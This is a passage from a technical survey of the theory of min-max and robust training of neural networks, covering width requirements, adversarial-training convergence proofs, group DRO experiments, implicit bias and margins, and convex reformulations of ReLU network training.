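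The exponent depends on the data. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, each scaled to length one. The proof needs the gradients at the start to be smaller than roughly the squared radius of the safe region. The gradients grow at most like $\sqrt{nm}\,\sigma_{\max}(X)$ and the squared radius grows like $m/\sigma_{\max}(X)^2$, so the width must be at least of order

$$m\gtrsim n\,\sigma_{\max}(X)^6.$$

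If the inputs point evenly in all directions, $\sigma_{\max}(X)^2=n/d$ and the bound becomes $n^4/d^3$. This equals the stated $n^3/d$ only when $n$ is about $d^2$, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis assume in the last line of the proof. For CIFAR-10, $d^2$ is about 9.4 million, far more than the number of images. The bound $n^4/d^3$ is then about $2\times10^8$.

Pixel values are never negative, so unprocessed real images share a large common component rather than pointing evenly in all directions. If two normalised images have an inner product of 0.5 on average, $\sigma_{\max}(X)^2$ is at least 25,000, compared with about 16 for evenly spread inputs. For arbitrary fixed data, the paper gives a bound of order $n^4$, or about $6\times10^{18}$ units for CIFAR-10.

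In the appendix, the constant in the path-length bound contains the term $20\ell^2\eta_\phi^2/\mu_2$, where $\eta_\phi$ is the maximiser's step size, but the simplified formula that follows leaves it out. The proof relies on a small step size for the minimiser to absorb the constants, but with $\eta_\phi=1/\ell$ this term equals $20/\mu_2$ however small the minimiser's step size is. Unless a different argument deals with this term, the required width could be larger than stated.

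In slides for a talk on the paper, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare their cubic requirement with a known width of order $n^{1.5}$ for ordinary training, which would be about 11 million neurons for CIFAR-10. They present their condition as sufficient and leave open whether it is necessary. The paper also cites work on ordinary training that needs only about $\sqrt n$ neurons, or about 224 for CIFAR-10. Part of the gap comes from the proof. In ordinary training, a careful choice of step size can keep the weights in the safe region, but the min-max proof also needs training to start close to equilibrium.

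### Do adversarial training and group DRO meet the conditions?

The theorem on trained weights makes five main assumptions:

- Each network is fully connected and has one hidden layer.
- The activation function is twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, is zero at zero, and is not an odd function. This excludes ReLU and tanh but allows the smooth alternative GELU.
- The inputs have length one and are varied enough to keep the Jacobian well conditioned.
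- The latent payoff is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other, and the two outputs interact only through the bilinear term $u^\top Av$.
- The game in the parameters has a saddle point.

Whether the last assumption holds depends mostly on what the networks can represent. A strongly convex-concave latent game has exactly one saddle point $(u^*,v^*)$. If the networks can output this point, any parameters that produce it form a saddle point of the parameter game. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis argue that the assumption is mild partly because training stays in a bounded region. Boundedness alone does not guarantee a saddle point, since the game $\sin(x+y)$ has none even when both players are limited to $[0,2\pi]$.

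Adversarial training fails the fourth condition, because the perturbation passes through the classifier itself. Consider a linear model with one weight $w$, one input $x$, the target $y$ and the squared loss:

$$\tfrac12\big(w(x+\delta)-y\big)^2.$$

The expansion contains the term $\tfrac12w^2\delta^2$, so the interaction between the players is not purely bilinear. The loss also curves upwards in $\delta$, so the adversary's problem is not concave. Subtracting a penalty $\tfrac12k\delta^2$ would make the adversary's problem concave if $w^2<k$, but the interaction would still not be bilinear. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list adversarial examples among their applications "under appropriate conditions", but they don't say which conditions would give the loss the required form. The theorem also places no limit on either player's choices, although they suggest ways to extend it to simple limits.

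Group DRO comes closer, but its payoff is linear in the group weights, not strongly concave. The weights also multiply losses that are non-linear in the scores, so the interaction is not bilinear either. Strong convexity can fail too, because the payoff does not depend on the scores for a group's images when the adversary puts no weight on that group. Cross-entropy also flattens out as the score of the correct class grows, so it is strongly convex only with an added penalty on the scores.

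Subtracting a penalty such as $\tfrac\gamma2\|q-\tfrac1K\|^2$, where $K$ is the number of groups, makes the adversary's problem strongly concave but changes the objective. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 1.4, the objective without the penalty is 1.4. With $\gamma=2$, the adversary's best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the objective falls to 0.98. Training would then no longer minimise only the worst-off group's loss.

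### Wide networks in adversarial training

In 2019, Gao and colleagues analysed adversarial training directly, without looking for a saddle point. They asked whether training brings the surrogate loss (the loss under the attack used in training) close to the lowest robust loss achievable near the starting weights.

Their first theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth. Only the matrices between hidden layers train, while the first and last layers keep their random values. After each gradient step, a projection moves the weights back to the nearest point of a ball around the start. Inside the ball, each trained matrix lies within $R/\sqrt m$ of its initial value. If the network has $H$ trained layers and the width is at least of order

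$$\max\Big(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\varepsilon^7},\;d^2\Big),$$

then with high probability some step of the run has a surrogate loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest robust loss in the ball. Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error in the loss, not the size of the perturbation.

The proof treats the attack as an opponent that picks a new loss function at every step. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the average loss of parameters $\theta$ on the images as perturbed at step $t$. A wide network is almost linear in its weights near the start, so $\ell_t$ is almost convex there. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters in the ball with the lowest robust loss. For convex $\ell_t$, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ with gradient norm at most $G$ satisfies

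$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\alpha\big(\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta^*)\big)+\alpha^2G^2,$$

and the projection can only bring $\theta_{t+1}$ closer to $\theta^*$. Adding up $T$ such inequalities gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta^*)+\frac{D^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the start to $\theta^*$. With $\alpha=\varepsilon/G^2$ and $T=D^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps, the last two terms add up to $\varepsilon$. The number of steps grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, much faster than under a PL condition, which the surrogate loss does not satisfy.

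The guarantee covers only the attack used in training, as the two sums show. The left sum contains $\ell_t(\theta_t)$, the surrogate loss of the current network. The right sum contains $\ell_t(\theta^*)$, which uses perturbations chosen against a different network and so cannot exceed the robust loss of $\theta^*$. The inequality therefore compares a surrogate loss with a robust loss. If the attack leaves every image unchanged, the theorem still applies but guarantees only a low ordinary loss. If the attack always finds the exact worst perturbation, the surrogate loss equals the robust loss and the guarantee covers every allowed perturbation. If the attack is PGD, the theorem guarantees only that PGD will fail on the training images.

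The bound increases sharply with depth, since doubling $H$ multiplies the first term by $2^{16}=65{,}536$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only worsen their bound, because the analysis uses no structure in the network other than its width. The bound therefore isn't evidence that deeper networks train worse.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the ball contains a robust network. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues proved convergence without the projection at a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$. They then showed that a robust network exists within some radius $R$ if the functions that the neural tangent kernel generates include a robust classifier. That radius can be very large. In a worked case with squared ReLU activation, it makes the required width grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(d)}$, which is exponential in the input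 dimension $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the constant in the exponent set to one, CIFAR-10 would need $10^{3072}$ units.

In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed this exponential dependence on the dimension for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer, without using the projection. They assume that the training images are far apart compared with the perturbations. If every two images are at least $\Delta$ apart and the adversary can move each by at most $\rho$ in Euclidean distance, the separation is $\gamma=\Delta(\Delta-2\rho)$, and the required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$.

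They construct a robust network explicitly. For images of length one, the inner product of two images is close to one only if they are close together. The target function is

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where the polynomial $q$ is close to 1 when $x$ is within $\rho$ of the training image $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is at least $\Delta-\rho$ away. On any perturbed training image, all terms but one nearly vanish, leaving the correct label. The smaller the gap between "near" and "far", the steeper $q$ must be, and the higher its degree. Zhang and colleagues use a degree of up to $(24/\gamma)\ln(48n/\varepsilon)$ and prove that a wide enough ReLU network can approximate $f^*$ with weights close to their random starting values.

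The result is more favourable when the separation is larger. For random points in high dimension, Zhang and colleagues give $\Delta\approx1.22$, so $\gamma\approx1.37$ when $\rho=0.05$. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$ is then about 14,000, and the degree of $q$ is about 300. If the closest images were only 0.3 apart, $\gamma$ would be 0.06 and the factor would be about $10^{95}$. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from 500 random CIFAR-10 images to their nearest neighbours and concluded that probably only a very small fraction lie too close together. They suggest leaving such images out of training and counting them as errors.

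The function $f^*$ memorises the training set. It is close to zero on a new image far from every training image, so a proof based on it is no reason to expect good performance on new data. As in the earlier work, the convergence theorem bounds the loss only under the attack used in training. Zhang and colleagues left the extension to deeper networks open, as did Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis for their games.

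### How much capacity robust fitting requires

These theorems give widths sufficient for training to succeed. Gao and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which concerns what an architecture can represent, regardless of how it is trained. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the architecture can label in every possible way using two labels.

An architecture that can fit any labels on any $n$ points more than $2r$ apart, while keeping each label constant within a distance $r$ of its point, must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Without the robustness requirement, some four-layer networks can fit any $n$ points with a VC dimension of at most order $n\log n$. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, these bounds are about $1.5\times10^8$ and $5.4\times10^5$, ignoring constants.

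A geometric argument shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose $d$ points in general position lie in a cluster much smaller than $r$. A flat boundary can divide them into any two groups. If one ball of radius $r$ lies on each side of the boundary, close to it, each ball covers all the points on its side, because its surface is almost flat at the scale of the cluster. An architecture that can fit the two ball centres robustly with opposite labels can therefore label the $d$ points in any way. With $n$ centres, the same construction works for $n/2$ separate clusters, or $nd/2$ points.

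The bound applies to architectures that can handle every well-separated set of points with every labelling. A particular set of images with sensible labels may need much less capacity. A network can also gain the required capacity from depth, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $H$ layers is of order $HW$ up to logarithmic factors. The bound therefore does not show that width in particular is necessary, though Gao and colleagues conclude that greater width is in some sense necessary for robustness.

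## Which solution is chosen when many fit the training data equally well?

A network with enough capacity can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. If every group's loss is zero, the weighted sum in group DRO is zero whatever weights the adversary chooses, so any network that fits all the examples minimises both the worst-group loss and the average loss. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, but the argument still holds approximately. In Waterbirds, if the average loss over the whole training set is 0.0001, the average loss is below 0.009 even for the 56 waterbirds on land.

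In adversarial training, such ties are harder to reach, because they arise only between networks that fit every allowed perturbation of every training image.

Networks that do equally well on the training objective can still give different outputs on new data. Suppose a linear model with three weights has to output 1 on the input $(1,0,1)$ and $-1$ on $(0,1,1)$. The weights $(1+c,\,-1+c,\,-c)$ do this for any $c$, but they output $-c$ on the unseen input $(0,0,1)$, so that output can take any value. With the squared loss, every gradient is a linear combination of the two training inputs. Gradient descent from zero can therefore reach only weights that are such combinations, and the only ones that fit both examples are $(1,-1,0)$, where $c=0$. Counting one example a hundred times more than the other changes the steps gradient descent takes, but it still converges to these weights.

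*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this conclusion to a broad class of methods that includes most forms of DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) *Contextures* (2025) restates the result as convergence of all these methods to the same parameters under certain assumptions, including that the model has more parameters than training examples. In a network whose Jacobian changes during training, the group weights could still affect which solution is reached. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) also points out that the earlier demonstrations on neural networks all used losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy.

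### Group DRO with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a residual network with 50 layers, on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA has 162,770 training portraits of celebrities, which the network classifies by hair colour. Gender is the unreliable clue, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. For MultiNLI, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on 206,175 pairs of sentences to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs contain such a word when the first sentence implies the second.

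The table gives their accuracies on the worst group of test data, in per cent.

| Dataset | Training objective | Standard regularisation | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average loss | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Average loss | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Average loss | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
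| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, every network reached at least 99% accuracy on its worst group of training data. Group DRO then brought almost no gain on CelebA and MultiNLI. It was 17 points better on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the failure of group DRO as general. The Waterbirds networks trained with and without the method both labelled every training image correctly, so the choice of objective apparently affected which of the fitting networks training reached.

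An $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. The choice of objective then mattered a great deal. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with average-loss training and 97.5% with group DRO. Stopping after a few passes through the data had a similar effect and lowered group DRO's average test accuracy by one to three points. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT.

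Networks still overfitted small groups more than large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds network, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

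In the same study, with both methods tuned, fixed weights that make every group count equally came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, with 88.0% against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8% against group DRO's 77.7%, slightly below ordinary training.

More recent work supports the need for regularisation. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied a variant of group DRO to the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A stronger $\ell_2$ penalty narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This reduces the spread by a third, although the paper describes it as roughly a halving. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used group DRO to correct networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way. Group DRO generally worked better than retraining only the last layer on a small subset of the data, but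 took longer. On one synthetic dataset, it corrected about half of the minority examples and lost some accuracy on the majority.

The effect of network size on worst-group accuracy is less clear. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, cite one study in which widening a ResNet-18 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and another in which using larger pretrained networks did not lower it. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned several families of pretrained networks with ordinary training, not group DRO, and without early stopping. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only with suitable class balancing.

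The best way to balance the classes depended on the dataset. CelebA has 5.71 non-blond portraits for every blond one. When LaBonte and colleagues gave blond portraits more weight or sampled them more often, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training. They suspect that the network overfitted to the few blond men. Discarding non-blond portraits worked better. On Waterbirds, however, this method discarded about 70% of the landbirds, including some from the already small group photographed over water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

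### Two margins in a linear classifier

When the objective ranks many solutions equally, implicit bias determines which one training reaches. Take two training examples, $x$ with label $+1$ and $-x$ with label $-1$. The first entry of $x$ is 1, and the other hundred entries are 0.2 each. Two weight vectors that classify both examples correctly are

$$w_A=(1,\,0.2,\,\dots,\,0.2),\qquad w_B=(1,\,0,\,\dots,\,0).$$

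On $x$, $w_A$ gives a score of $1+100\times0.04=5$, and $w_B$ gives 1. The margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero, so it depends on how size is measured. In an $\ell_2$ attack, the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most some $r$, and the score can drop by at most $r\|w\|_2$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, the largest drop is again $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The margin is therefore the score divided by $\|w\|_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and by $\|w\|_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

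| Weights | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin |
|---|---|---|
| $w_A$ | $5/\sqrt5\approx2.24$ | $5/21\approx0.24$ |
| $w_B$ | 1 | 1 |

Among linear classifiers, $w_A$ has the largest possible $\ell_2$ margin on these examples, and $w_B$ has the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ margin. Under an $\ell_2$ attack of length 1.5, the score of $w_A$ stays above 1.6, while that of $w_B$ falls to $-0.5$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.3, the score of $w_B$ stays at 0.7, while that of $w_A$ falls to $-1.3$.

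In ordinary training, the optimiser determines which solution is found. Every gradient is a multiple of $x$, so gradient descent from zero moves in the direction of $w_A$. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always the first weight, so it moves in the direction of $w_B$. Both methods drive the loss to zero.

Similar results hold for deep networks in ordinary training. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) studies homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the parameters by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. It proves that, with infinitely small steps, a margin that depends on the optimiser starts to grow once the network labels every training example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that the optimiser Adam is biased towards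 a large "$\ell_\infty$ margin" if the learning rate decays. Here the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the parameters, not the perturbation. For a linear classifier, dividing the score by the largest absolute weight gives the margin against $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Adam's bias therefore does not imply robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Robust training changes the bias without removing it. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps against $\ell_\infty$ attacks converges in direction to the weights that maximise

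$$\min_i\ \frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The result assumes a linear classifier, an exponential loss and data that some linear classifier can separate robustly. In the example, subtracting $\varepsilon$ from every entry of $x$ and replacing negative results with zero gives gradient descent's weights, up to scale. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ they are proportional to $(0.9,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.1)$, whose $\ell_\infty$ margin is only $2.9/10.9\approx0.27$. Coordinate descent still leads to $w_B$, with a margin of 1, and both methods bring the robust loss to zero. Gradient descent also leads to $w_B$ once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.2. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, at the largest perturbation that still allows robust separation, the solution is the same whatever norm the optimiser uses.

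The solution with the larger margin on the training data is not always better on new data. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a new positive example whose first entry is 1 and other entries are 0. Under attack, $w_B$ gives a score of 0.9, while the weights from gradient descent give $0.9-1.09=-0.19$ and misclassify it. If instead the first entry is 0 and the others are 0.2, gradient descent's weights give 0.91 and $w_B$ gives $-0.1$. In the bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues, the better solution also depends on the data. Solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm, such as $w_B$, have the better guarantee when only a few inputs determine the label, while those with a small $\ell_2$ norm have it when many inputs matter but each example contains only a few non-zero ones.

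An earlier analysis of gradient descent in this setting required a step size of order $e^{-\Theta(\sqrt d)}$ for inputs with $d$ values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that is about $10^{-24}$ if the constant in the exponent is one. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves faster convergence to the robust maximum-margin direction than was previously known, using an inequality that holds for any positive step size.

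### Changing the bias by changing the parameters

An architecture can change the implicit bias without changing what the network can represent. In a diagonal linear network, each weight of a linear classifier is the difference of two squares:

$$w_j=u_{j}^2-v_{j}^2.$$

The network can compute exactly the same functions as the linear classifier, but gradient descent now acts on $u$ and $v$.

Without an attack, $w_A/5$ and $w_B$ both give $x$ a score of 1. Gradient descent tends towards short parameter vectors. In the ordinary linear classifier, the parameter vectors $w_A/5$ and $w_B$ have lengths 0.45 and 1, so gradient descent leads to $w_A/5$. In the diagonal network, the smallest possible sum of squared parameters for a given $w$ is $\|w\|_1$, because one member of each pair can be zero. This sum is 4.2 for $w_A/5$ and 1 for $w_B$, so gradient descent tends towards $w_B$ instead.

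Tsilivis and colleagues showed that, in robust training, gradient descent on the diagonal network converges in direction to a stationary point of a problem equivalent to minimising $\|w\|_1$ among robust classifiers, provided the robust loss goes to zero. They expect this point to be the global minimum but did not prove it.

The simulations used synthetic data and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When both the inputs and the rule that labelled them had 512 non-zero entries, all the methods generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In robust training with few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was over 20 points larger for gradient descent on the ordinary linear classifier than for the alternatives, a bigger difference than the bounds had suggested. Coordinate descent had no advantage when the inputs were sparse and the labelling rule was not.

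Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Gradient descent and sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, sign descent was 4.11 points better on average over three runs. It also avoided robust overfitting, in which the robust loss rises on test data while still falling on training data. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent generalised better. The convolutional networks also had bias terms and a harder task, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the reversal.

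### How the activation function affects what units learn

The activation function can also affect the bias, even in ordinary training. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer on data from $k$ clusters. Each cluster has one of two labels, and the cluster centres lie at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin in nearly perpendicular directions. A network with one unit per cluster can classify such data and withstand $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. If each label has a substantial share of the clusters, gradient descent with infinitely small steps instead converges to networks that classify new data well but fail under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

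This result holds at any width and from any starting point that leads to a small enough training loss. Frei and colleagues showed that a single perturbation direction, up to sign, fools all such networks on almost all inputs. The earlier *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) also describes a setting in which a robust network exists but training does not find it. In both cases, training tends towards a large margin relative to the size of the parameters, but this does not guarantee a large distance between the images and the decision boundary.

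Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, attributed the weakness to what the hidden units learn. In their version, the $K$ cluster centres have length one and are exactly perpendicular. They compared two classifiers. The first has one unit for the average direction of each class. The second has one unit per cluster and uses a different activation function.

Suppose $K=10$, with six positive clusters and four negative ones. The first classifier sums an image's components along the positive centres and, separately, along the negative centres. It applies a ReLU to each sum, then subtracts the negative result from the positive one. At a positive centre, its score is 1. An attacker can lower all six positive components by 0.1 and raise all four negative ones by 0.1. Both sums are then 0.4, so the score is zero. This perturbation has length $0.1\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$.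 In general, the required length is $1/\sqrt K$, which is only 0.1 for 100 clusters.

The second classifier applies a ReLU to each component separately and raises the result to a power $p$ before adding. With $p=3$, the same attack leaves a score of $0.9^3-4\times0.1^3=0.725$. The attacker now has to move the image halfway to a negative centre, a distance of $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ however many clusters there are.

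Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version so that training would find the second classifier. For inputs of length one, this version multiplies a unit's ordinary ReLU output by $\cos^{p-1}\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. When training starts from very small weights, the units first change direction and only later grow. With a ReLU, all the examples that activate a unit pull on it equally, so it tends towards the class average. With $p=3$, examples closer to the unit's direction pull harder. If a unit has a cosine of 0.8 with one centre and 0.4 with another, the first centre pulls four times as hard as the second, and the unit tends towards the first.

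Min and Vidal proved how robust the two classifiers are and part of the claim about how units turn, but only conjectured that training ends at these classifiers. Simulations with 2,000 hidden units and ten clusters supported the conjecture. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent leads ReLU units to average the centres, and argued that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that ordinary training on such clusters with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the greatest possible $\ell_2$ robustness.

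The polynomial activation also helped on real images, but apparently for a different reason. Min and Vidal (2024) trained networks with 500 hidden units, without adversarial training, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Networks with larger values of $p$ were more accurate than a ReLU network under an $\ell_\infty$ attack and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, the units did not learn individual digits, but the hidden layer's outputs were more varied. Min and Vidal suspect that this variety made the networks more robust.

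## Which other kinds of structure help, and what do they cost?

Making the network wider or changing its activation function leaves the training problem non-convex. Researchers have also tried replacing it with a convex problem, correcting the gradients for the network's non-linearity, and giving the attacker a separate objective. Each approach has a drawback, such as limiting which networks can be used or weakening the definition of a solution.

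### Convex training of one-hidden-layer networks

A ReLU unit is linear in its weights as long as the same images activate it. Let the rows of $X$ be the training images, and let the unit's activation pattern $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each image that activates the unit and a 0 for every other image. If the unit has input weights $u$ and output weight $\alpha>0$, it contributes $\alpha DXu$ to the outputs. Setting $v=\alpha u$ turns this into $DXv$, which is linear in $v$. The vector $v$ must also satisfy the linear constraints $(2D-I)Xv\ge0$ so that it produces the pattern $D$.

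An $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights stays convex too. Among all pairs $(u,\alpha)$ with the same product $v$, the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|u\|^2+\alpha^2)$ is $\|v\|$. With a second vector $w_i$ for units with negative output weights, training becomes

$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\ \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big)$$

under the pattern constraints, where $P$ is the number of possible patterns. Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that this convex problem has the same minimum as ordinary training with the penalty if the network is wide enough. For $n$ images, $n+1$ hidden units suffice.

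Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, extended the method to adversarial training. A perturbation can switch a unit on or off, so they require every unit to keep its pattern under all allowed perturbations. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can change the product of an image with $v_i$ by at most $\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1$, so the constraint becomes

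$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and likewise for $w_i$. In geometric terms, the allowed perturbations of each training image form a box, and the boundary where a unit switches on may not cut through any box. This excludes the earlier ReLU unit on which the attack stalled, because that unit switches on within the perturbation limit.

The network is then linear inside each box, so the worst perturbation has a formula, as it does for a linear classifier. With labels $y_k=\pm1$ and the hinge loss, which is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, the worst-case loss on image $x_k$ is

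$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y_k\,s_k\cdot x_k+\varepsilon\|s_k\|_1\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the sum of $v_i-w_i$ over the patterns that are active on that image. Training needs no PGD, so no attack can stall, and every local minimum is global.

The constraints exclude many networks, so the constrained minimum is only an upper bound on the lowest penalised robust loss that the architecture can achieve. Each new training image adds another box for every unit to avoid, so the constraints tighten as the dataset grows.

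The number of patterns is also a problem. If the images span $r$ dimensions, Bai and colleagues cite the bound

$$P\le\min\Big\{2^n,\ 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r\Big\}.$$

For 40 points in a plane this is 11,239, but for 600 images with 147 pixel values each it is about $10^{156}$, and perturbations can add more patterns. The method therefore samples patterns at random. If the sample is large enough, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For 600 images, with both failure probabilities in the theorem set to 10%, the sample needs about 12,000 patterns.

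The image experiment used 36 patterns, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The task was to tell birds from ships in 600 shrunken CIFAR-10 images, with at most 72 hidden units. Over seven runs, convex adversarial training was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images than back-propagation with FGSM or PGD. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 79.56% on unaltered images to 45.60% under PGD. An earlier method that uses a linear program to bound only the inner maximisation reached 58.65% under PGD, also below the convex method.

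Convex training also reached a lower training objective than back-propagation. Its objective measures the exact worst-case loss, whereas an attack can only underestimate a network's robust loss, so this is evidence that back-propagation stopped at a worse solution. Training against PGD also sometimes oscillated.

A better solution on the training data can still do worse on new data. Bai and colleagues showed this with ordinary training on 11,809 handwritten 2s and 8s, using the squared loss and 24 sampled patterns:

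| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 s |
| Convex problem, ten iterations | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 s |
| Convex problem, solved precisely | 1.1 | 70.99% | 14,879 s |

They attribute the poor result of the precise solution to overfitting. With the cross-entropy loss, the precise solution was only 0.7 points behind back-propagation.

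### Networks that are convex in one input and concave in another

The convexity above concerns a network's parameters. In *Saddle Networks*, Warin (2026) instead designed networks that are convex in one input, $x$, and concave in another, $y$. They are meant to learn the payoff function of a game in which one player chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$.

The building block is an input-convex network, which has non-negative weights between its hidden layers and activation functions that are convex and never decrease. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and such an activation keeps it convex. A saddle network multiplies functions of $x$ by functions of $y$ and adds up the products. For example,

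$$(1+x^2)(4-y^2),\qquad |y|\le2,$$

is convex in $x$ because the second factor is never negative, and concave in $y$ because the first is positive. Other terms combine a non-positive convex function of $x$ with a non-negative convex function of $y$, and the network also adds a convex function of $x$ alone and a concave function of $y$ alone.

The trained function is convex-concave for any weights training reaches, so a game with this payoff on closed, bounded convex sets has a saddle point that standard methods can find. Training the weights is still a non-convex problem. Restricting them to non-negative values doesn't make it convex, since the earlier one-unit example with loss $(aw-1)^2$ is non-convex even for positive weights.

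Warin proves that saddle networks can approximate any continuous convex-concave function of two scalars $x$ and $y$ if the mixed derivative $\partial^4f/\partial x^2\partial y^2$ does not change sign. The proof does not extend to higher-dimensional inputs.

In the experiments, the networks were trained to fit known functions, without an adversary. The version built from input-convex networks had a lower mean error than COMONet, an earlier architecture with shape constraints, on six of eight functions with five-dimensional $x$ and $y$. The exceptions were the two simplest functions. It took 1.7 times as long to train as COMONet. As the number of product terms rose from 1 to 128, the errors fell and generally varied less between runs. Warin suggests that the runs were converging towards very similar functions.

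The same design would be very restrictive for an image classifier. In a two-class problem, an attacker lowers the score of positive images and raises the score of negative ones. If the score is convex in the image, any local minimum is global, which makes the attack on positive images easy. The attack on negative images can still have many local maxima. Ensuring in the same way that these are all global would require the score to be concave as well, and therefore linear.

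### Algorithms that use the latent game

An algorithm can also correct for the way a network turns parameter changes into output changes. Suppose a player's outputs are $u=F(\theta)$, with Jacobian $J$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the latent payoff with respect to $u$. A small gradient step of size $\gamma$ changes the outputs by about $-\gamma JJ^\top g$. The matrix $JJ^\top$ speeds up movement in some output directions and slows it in others.

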